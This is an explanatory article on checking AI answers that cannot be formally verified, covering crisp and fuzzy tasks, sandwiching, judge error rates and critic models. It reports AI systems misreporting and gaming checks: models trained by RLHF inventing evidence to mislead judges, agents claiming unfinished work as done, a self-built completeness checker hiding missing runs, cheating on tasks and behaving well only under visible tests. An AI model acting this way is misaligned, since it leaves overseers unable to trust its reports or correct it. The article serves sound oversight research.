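# Checking AI answers that cannot be formally verified: oversight, critique and testing

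## Why some AI answers cannot be settled by proof or an answer key

A machine can check many of the answers that AI systems now give. A proof checker goes through a mathematical argument step by step and accepts or rejects it, and a test suite runs a program and lists the cases in which it fails. But a person or another AI has to judge other answers, such as whether doctors can learn anything about older patients from a drug trial in young adults, or whether a body of research shows an AI system to be safe. A wrong judgment may never be discovered. Much of the work on scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system, usually with help from AI, concerns answers like these.

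Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its next model is honest. It gives the job to an AI agent, a model that works through long tasks by itself, writing and running code. The agent runs fifty experiments, the new model tells the truth in all of them, and the agent concludes that it is honest. The company still needs a way to tell if that conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a model tells the truth in fifty experiments, and an AI agent concludes that it is honest. A lie in a fifty-first experiment would undermine that conclusion, if somebody thought of running it, and so would a fault shared by all fifty. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one such fault, in which the agent saves its evaluation under a file name like scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being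 tested. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would then pass all fifty times. A reviewer could rerun the code and recompute every average without finding the mistake, because it is in the step from "it told the truth here" to "it is honest", which no program checks.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. Ground truth is the correct answer, which can exist without the judge having it. Jan Leike said in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "The ground truth is out there somewhere, we usually don't get it". Formal verification means a machine-checked proof that a system or an argument meets a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what it has to satisfy. Such a proof settles whatever the specification covers, but honesty in a language model has no agreed specification. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026)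 point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that even where a specification exists, people still have to check that it is the right one.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei names two marks of a checkable task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, and checking is fast. Wei argues that the more checkable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If that is right, AI systems will tend to improve fastest on the work that people need the least help supervising.

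On a fuzzy task, the criteria are hard to write down and reasonable experts may disagree. This is not always a problem. Few people could define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they can recognise one reliably, so a company can train or test a model on their judgements. People are much less reliable at judging what an experiment implies, which is also a fuzzy question. The institute's paper calls the troublesome cases hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and defines them as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

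Systematic errors are harder to fix than random ones. A company can hire more judges to cancel out random errors, but if the judges all lean the same way, a larger panel will return the same wrong answer with more confidence. Training makes this worse, because an AI rewarded for work people approve of will come to make the mistakes they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and it took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 to dislodge it. The example also shows that a field can correct a shared error. But the wrong theory of light harmed nobody in the meantime, whereas a wrong verdict on a powerful AI system might cause harm before anyone corrects it.

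Two projects from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, closely resemble the fifty experiments, and in both a crisp question is part of a fuzzy one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. For deception they used a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and a narrow definition, which was that the model, under pressure, states something it knows to be false. The researchers scored every method on benchmarks and hid one benchmark from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose their problem partly because whether a method raises a score is a crisp question, and they contrasted it with the institute's hard-to-supervise tasks. Anthropic had started with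 the fuzzier question of whether a model with a high score is honest.

A correct score can be a poor guide to how much a result is worth. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on a full-size Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough signal out of the larger model and that the method itself may be sound, but that is also a fuzzy judgment.

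Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety research is this hard to judge. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) is fairly hopeful. He thinks much of the work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he expects the most trouble with conceptual research, which is tested mainly by humans thinking about it. He also observes that people seldom judge work by its content alone. Someone who cannot follow the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because they know competent professors wrote it in good faith. There is less evidence of this kind for trusting an AI author, and some of the evidence is a reason for distrust. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that in his experience AI systems oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly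 on larger and harder tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experiments are as safe a category as Carlsmith suggests. Even a task that looks well defined, such as automatically probing a model for bad behaviour, involves choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the setting and how to read a transcript. The revealing file name is an example that supports their view, because it is a flaw in an ordinary experiment that involves no philosophy, and every number the experiment produced would still be correct.

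### Four reasons why checking is hard

AI answers can be hard to check for several different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares splitting tasks into easy and hard to verify with splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. At least four difficulties should be treated separately, because what helps with one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes there is no agreed criterion. Two readers want different things from a short story, and no further fact decides between them. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this in mathematical form. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is to begin with, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ratio R = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then a ceiling on the reliability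 of any model, however large. What is missing splits into two parts:

1 − R = δᵣ + δᵤ

More information would remove δᵣ, but nothing would remove δᵤ, because it comes from subjective matters that have no fixed value. Both are zero for arithmetic and formal proofs. A medical diagnosis has only δᵣ, since further tests could in principle settle it. Creative writing and open-ended advice have some δᵤ, so they fall short of full reliability whatever anyone adds to the prompt. The scheme covers whether an answer is fixed, not whether anyone can tell what it is, so a proof too long for any mathematician to read still counts as fully verifiable. The honesty question may well have some δᵤ, because people can disagree about whether a model that keeps quiet about an awkward fact has been dishonest. Until they settle that, the fifty experiments have no single thing to measure.

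Other questions have a definite answer but give the judge too much material to check easily. Marro and colleagues write that confirming an entire 50-page proof is correct may be infeasible, though a person can often check a single step once someone has alleged an error in it. The reviewer of the fifty experiments faces code, logs and transcripts, possibly more than a team could read in a month. This is probably the mildest of the four difficulties, since more money and time reduce it. One reader of the LessWrong post replied that AI would take over tasks that are hard to check only because of the work involved much sooner than the rest.

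Extra time does little to help a judge who lacks the expertise. Samuel Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, presented GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that isolates this difficulty. The questions are written by people with PhD-level training in parts of biology, physics or chemistry. Someone else from the same subfield can answer them, but a scientist from another field does poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Some questions span so many specialities that no single expert can judge the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses what a narrow expert can still offer, a "complementary label", which says that a given option is not the answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what condition a patient has but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition.

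Sometimes even experts learn the right answer late or never. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect. A company that wants an AI to make money can score it on a virtual trading wallet, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct evidence but costs more if it goes wrong, and a reckless company could probably survive several attempts even at the last step. Safety research may have no such series of steps. The direct test of whether a vastly capable model is safe is to release it, and if it turns out to be unsafe, there may be no second try. Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". The argument depends on how much people can learn from milder tests on weaker models,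 which Griffin leaves open. Readers who expect models to change gradually between generations will find it less alarming.

### Sandwiching: testing judges who do not know the answer

To find out whether an oversight method works, an experimenter must know when the judge got the answer right, but nobody knows the answers to the questions that matter most. Researchers usually get around this by choosing questions that are hard for the judge but manageable for someone else. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first to test it.

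The name "sandwiching" refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of two groups of people. Experts can do the task and recognise good work. Non-experts know what they want but cannot do the task or check it unaided. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once they are satisfied, the experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the method and start again. Cotra's example was testing whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical journals. The aim is a method reliable enough for the non-experts to succeed on the first attempt, without experts to grade the result.

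Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used an existing answer key instead of experts, and participants only chatted with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, without retraining it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and represented tasks where people lack expertise. The others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, too little to read a whole story, so these questions represented tasks with too much material to read.

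| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People helped by an unreliable model did better than either they or the model did alone, but they were much too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, yet only 81% of those answers were correct. They were therefore nearly certain of about 16 of their 22 wrong answers. In the transcripts, participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and they knew too little about the field to object.

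The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group, who had scored 84% or 89% unaided and so no longer counted as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible when overseeing real questions that have no answer key, though their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. More recent studies have moved beyond multiple choice. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, the non-experts are users who describe the software they want and leave an AI to build it.

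Sandwiching is most useful for ruling methods out. If non-experts using a method cannot reach answers that experts already know, no one should trust it on questions whose answers no one knows. Success is harder to interpret. Bowman called it a big open question whether judges who have practised on checkable questions will cope in a domain that is "significantly harder and more alien". Judges may have blind spots that practice cannot remove, and some true answers may have no supporting argument simple enough for a person to follow.

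The design also depends on the experts being right. A sandwiching question is hard only for the judge, but on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, people in general judge badly, and that can include whoever wrote the answer key. If laypeople in 1870 had been asked to assess claims about the aether, physicists would have seemed the ideal experts to grade their answers, and the laypeople would have scored well by repeating the physicists' mistake.

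Bowkis and colleagues suggest another stand-in, research that people completed after the AI's training data ends, which partly avoids this problem. The experimenters know how the work came out but the AI does not, and the answer can come from results instead of expert opinion. Such cases would resemble questions that are answered late. But because a question enters the collection only once it has an answer, the collection cannot represent questions that are never answered, which might include whether a model would lie only when nobody could catch it.

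## Review by a single judge

The simplest way to check an AI's answer is to have one judge read it and accept or reject it. The appeal of this method comes from the idea that recognising good work takes less skill than producing it. If this is true of research, people could give AI systems work they couldn't do themselves and still tell whether it was done well.

### Is checking easier than producing?

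Sudoku is a clear example of a problem where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wei notes that a puzzle takes a long time to solve, because there are many candidates to try, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. Roughly speaking, the class NP holds the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P holds those it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

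Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, extended the idea well beyond puzzles in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can choose a smartphone they could never build. His main example was software. People reading a large program miss many of its bugs, but they can quickly confirm one if somebody names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. He accepted some exceptions, mostly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but he said that "alignment research is in fact easier to evaluate than to generate".

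The software example shows only that a bug is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, whereas a judge working alone has to make sure there are no bugs anywhere. Leike did not expect people to do this unaided. He planned for people to train an assistant on tasks they can judge, use it to judge harder tasks, and repeat this with a stronger assistant. He called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. His talk is therefore a better argument for giving judges help than for relying on a judge alone.

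John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than producing. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, since a few lines without loops are enough, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The usual reply is that a judge does not have to deal with every possible program. If a program is too complicated to follow, the judge can reject it and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops.

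This reply works when the producer can supply something that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors can be impractical. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check becomes easy. The fifty honesty experiments have no equivalent of the two primes. The agent can supply its genuine code, logs and transcripts, but the revealing file name may still have invalidated the conclusion. A judge who sees nothing wrong also wouldn't think to send the work back.

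Wentworth also argues from everyday purchases. His post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* contrasts his outlook with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's account thinks that checking solutions is generally easy and that delegating work is therefore viable. Wentworth expects that close study of the goods in his own house would show that many have faults buyers do not notice, such as bad ergonomics. Defenders of the principle answer that it claims only that checking is easier than producing, so a hidden fault in a chair is a counterexample only if building a better chair would be easier than finding the fault.

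Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Whether checking work is easier than doing it matters to someone deciding whether to delegate a task. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often its judge is wrong. Knowing that the judge would have found the research even harder to do helps little with that, so Wentworth's doubt is more relevant here.

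Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by accepting only work that is easy to check. Many websites do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format instead, which has fewer ways to do damage but does not let visitors do everything HTML allows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no output of an advanced AI is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. In his view, a system far more capable than people would consider options that they never would, and the world is too complicated for anyone to trace the effects of its plans. He has written that he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, but he thinks judges would miss errors even on that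 scale.

Chess partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. A weak player cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, because that depends on positions the player does not foresee. But as Leike said when chess came up in his talk, nobody has to understand the strategy to see who won. A judge who can watch many games to the end can therefore check a player whose moves they do not understand. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where the first failure might be irreversible. It is weaker when the work being judged is less advanced. Carlsmith, for instance, wants AI systems that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, and he does not think they need to be superintelligent.

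Carlsmith takes a middle position. He considers work that aims to raise a number, such as a model's benchmark score, easier to check than the empirical research he is hopeful about, and conceptual research the hardest to check. He also observes that anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI must believe that people can recognise a solution, but he adds that this only shows they can judge work by other people, not by AI.

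Review can go wrong even in the easiest category. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had several AI agents work in parallel to raise a score, then had a model merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored much better by blatantly cheating. The merging model did not clearly flag this, although it identified the cheating immediately when Greenblatt asked. At the conceptual end, no experiment can decide whether a model that keeps quiet about an awkward fact counts as honest. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

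His strategy is to automate empirical research first and use the extra labour to improve methods for judging everything else. It depends on empirical work being about as checkable as he believes.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

The value of a review depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

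(1 − p)f / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Review reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to 7.7% of those accepted, but the judge also rejects 80 right answers.

Now suppose the company trains the model on the judge's verdicts, so that it produces more of the kinds of answers that earned a reward. Mistakes that the judge catches earn nothing and become rarer, while those it misses earn as much as right answers and so persist or spread. This selection effect does not require the model to intend any deception. If the model is still right 80% of the time but 80% of its wrong answers now get through, the judge accepts 160 wrong answers, and 18% of the accepted answers are wrong.

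| Per 1,000 answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 7.7% |
| After training, same accuracy | 720 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 18.2% |
| After training, half as many errors | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 9.0% |

To the company, the training would seem to have worked, because the judge now accepts 88% of answers instead of 78%, but no more of the answers are right. Even a real improvement in the model may not be enough. The model in the last row makes half as many mistakes as the original, but its accepted answers are slightly more likely to be wrong. In the extreme case, if the model were still right 80% of the time but made only mistakes that the judge misses, 21.7% of accepted answers would be wrong. That is more than the 20% a user would get with no review, because the judge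 still rejects some right answers.

Picking the best of several attempts can have a similar effect without any training. If ten agents work on a problem and the judge keeps the most impressive report, a report that hides its failures has an advantage. Greenblatt noticed more cheating when he put more AI labour into a task, including by choosing among several attempts, though he allows that AIs may cheat more on large tasks anyway.

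A company could estimate f by planting errors. Leike described a randomised trial in which a person or an AI inserts a subtle flaw into a real answer, and the judge sees either the original or the flawed version. The share of flawed versions that the judge passes is an estimate of f. An audience member objected that judges might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of errors, and Leike agreed that the flaws should look natural. The selection effect is also a problem, because training changes which mistakes the model makes. An estimate from planted flaws, or from the model before training, may therefore be far too low afterwards.

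### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the selection effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. The judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, either to a question about a long story from QuALITY or to a programming problem from the APPS collection. The researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers, for models before and after RLHF.

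Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the story questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the stories, the trained models sometimes invented evidence or picked out passages that suited a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tried and was harder to read. The researchers had not set out to make the models misleading.

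These increases are smaller than the worked example's jump from 30% to 80%, but they are large enough to matter. Adding 24 points to the example's 30% would make about 13% of accepted answers wrong. The models were small and the judges were short of time, so the figures may not carry over to a specialist who has a week to check an answer. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce the effect by accident. The same pressure exists when the judge is an AI.

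### Work that looks better than it is

Greenblatt's April 2026 account describes what may be the same effect in daily use. It is based on one practitioner's experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often left them to run unsupervised on very hard tasks, which he says probably made the problems more common and easier to see than in typical use.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model's summary presented the leftover code as a feature for compatibility with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. In another case an AI ran a script to set up some new machines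 and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed.

Greenblatt thinks that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for appearing to succeed. He does not believe the models were deliberately sabotaging their work, and he admits that some cases may come from a lack of ability. His examples also suggest that what a judge asks can matter as much as how carefully the judge reads. The models usually answered truthfully when asked directly about a particular fault, but the judge had to think of the question. A second AI reviewer helped, although it too was sometimes fooled.

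He expected much of this to improve. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these models. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, but he doubted that this alone would fix faults that are hard to measure.

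The first evidence on newer models was limited. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt, working only from the company's published documents, guessed that it was somewhat better on the faults he had described, but not hugely. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. The LessWrong post *claude mythos preview was mocked by greenblatt and kokotajlo* later found his description similar in spirit to ten pages on the model's misbehaviour in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7. That comparison is one reader's impression, but a larger study has since provided counts.

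### What a finished paper does not show

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote scientific papers on questions that nobody had answered. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 projects as follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming work, and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent attempted every project with no time limit and was given the original paper, code and data, along with the full list of conditions. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then examined each new paper together with the code and logs behind it.

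Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether a paper reports its own work truthfully. Only one paper was both truthful and complete, and none met the scientists' standard. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had each of the most common integrity defects. A paper can have more than one defect.

| Agent | Paper and code do not match | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work | Failed the integrity check |
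|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 15 |

The check was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the conditions, 31 would have passed, all from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The count also doesn't compare the models with human scientists, who make reporting errors too. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication* that statcheck, a program that recomputes published statistics, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined.

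The differences between models partly support Greenblatt's forecast. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have completed work in 11 of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 did so in only 2. But this fault is easy to measure, because records show whether an experiment took place, and the agents knew beforehand that the judge would check. Greenblatt expected improvement on such faults, and it doesn't show whether models have become more candid about faults that are harder to measure.

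Someone reading only the finished papers could not have found most of these defects, because spotting a mismatch between a paper and its code requires seeing the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues collected examples from the judge's notes. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but its logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

The agents' own checks could mislead a reader further. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completeness checker from the script's list instead of from the plan, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished even though four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking of this general kind in the working records of 58 of the 64 submissions they examined.

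In an earlier Carnegie Mellon study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in automated research systems: badly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and picking the best result after the fact. They found that a reviewer with the logs and code detected such faults far more effectively than one with only the final paper. The logs help with the last fault, for example, because an agent that tries twenty variants and reports only the best can describe that one accurately, while the other nineteen appear only in the logs.

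Reading a paper can still reveal problems that an inspection of the records misses. Lee and colleagues gave the original scientists three of the new papers each, without saying which agent had written them, and compared their criticisms with the AI judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the scientists every time on whether a paper had met its stated goal. On scientific quality and impact, the judge's conditions covered about 75% of the scientists' criticisms, and its verdicts matched theirs on only 64% of those. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The AI judge had rated that paper's engagement with the literature as substantive, apparently because the paper included comparisons with earlier work.

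These results give mixed support to Carlsmith's view of empirical research. The projects were ordinary computational science, and an inspector with the records could find many faults. But reviewers usually judge such work by reading the paper, and they would have missed most of the faults that way.

Carelessness explains the unsupported numbers in the agents' papers better than invention does, though either way they mislead readers who rely on them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its new method with a score that the older comparison method had achieved. Another reported a 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum operations, but 1.57 was a time in seconds. The other six numbers appeared nowhere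 in the files, though some may have come from other publications or from calculations that the agent never saved.

In the same work, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured acceptance rates for a real judge. They gave an AI model the evidence that the human annotators had seen and asked it which numbers were properly supported. It accepted about 95% of the supported numbers and 36% of the unsupported ones. About 11% of the numbers it accepted were unsupported, compared with 25% before the check. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so these percentages do not describe the papers as a whole. Still, a current model with the right files had a higher false acceptance rate than the imaginary judge with a rate of 30%.

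Sometimes a better-qualified judge is available, one who has already worked on the problem and knows where the difficulties lie. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had each paper's human authors grade the result. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The method is slow, and it works only for questions that somebody has already studied closely.

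For most questions, a company has to choose a judge without knowing how good it is, and the choice can change the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, from a different company, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and scoring rules. The original judge had passed 6 on integrity, and the second passed 12. The original judge, an OpenAI model, was also one of the contestants and had given its own papers the best marks. The second judge also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, so favouritism probably does not explain their lead. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same paper, but the researchers did not determine which judge was right when the two disagreed.

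## Critics that look for faults

A critic is a person or model that looks for faults in an answer and shows any it finds to the judge. Without a critic, the judge has to think of every question that might expose a fault.

### How a judge checks one fault

The critic reads the question and the answer, then names a specific fault and points to where it is. The judge then checks that fault and decides whether to accept the answer.

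In the fifty honesty experiments, a critic might point out that the agent saved the evaluation as scheming_test.py, where the model could see the name. The judge can confirm this by opening the folder. Checking whether the name affected the results takes longer, but somebody can rename the file and run the experiments again. If the model then starts to lie, the agent's conclusion was wrong, and nobody had to read all the code and logs to discover the error.

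Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a witness. A witness proves an answer wrong, and a judge can check it by looking at a short excerpt. Examples include a counterexample to a step in a proof and a test case that makes a program fail. Witnesses work because a single broken step makes a long argument fail, so the judge doesn't have to follow the rest.

A critic's failure to find a fault proves little about whether an answer is right. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right and that the critic never leads the judge to reject a right one. If the critic exposes 90% of the wrong answers, the judge accepts the other 20, and 2.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it exposes only 30%, the judge accepts 140 wrong answers, and 14.9% of the accepted answers are wrong. In both cases, the judge sees only that the critic found no fault in the answers it accepted. Experimenters can measure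 a critic's detection rate on questions with an answer key, but on hard-to-check questions they have to guess the rate from its performance on other questions.

A critic can also do harm by inventing a fault, because a judge who believes it will reject good work. Some wrong answers also have no witness, meaning no specific fault that a critic can show the judge. Marro and colleagues give subjective questions as an example. Another is an interpretation of fifty experiments that is wrong as a whole even though every sentence in it is true.

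### Early critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to find faults in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's criticisms. People who had the criticisms found about 50% more faults.

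Most of the extra faults were minor, and some readers might have been accepting bad criticisms. The researchers therefore had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hidden fault that the writer recorded. Readers found the hidden fault 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted readers', so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

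Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model states all the faults it can detect. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw or its written criticisms, which people judged for validity and seriousness. The estimates picked out better answers than the criticisms did, which suggests that the model had detected flaws that it left out of its criticisms. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between estimates and criticisms narrowed as models grew. A judge who relies on an estimate alone has no stated reasons to check, so the critic in effect makes the decision.

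Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which they describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They had to reward good criticisms without always knowing what was wrong with the code, so they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The contractors also tried each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Raters could then check whether a criticism had found the planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which criticisms were good.

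CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The critic therefore found a useful number of missed errors, but most of the problems it reported did not lead to a much lower rating.

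CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial objections. The researchers built a setting that makes the critic more thorough or more cautious, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list and removed comments they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones. McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not test bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to.

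### When a critic helps the judge

The judges in these studies were people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic also helps an AI judge that is weaker than the model it judges. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy acted as the critic and decided whether to agree, whereas in a debate between two advocates each side has a position to defend. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer and no critic responded.

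The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The researchers scored it using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so the judge could not score well by approving everything. The table shows how much the critic raised that score and, among the correct verdicts whose transcripts the researchers reviewed, how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

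| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
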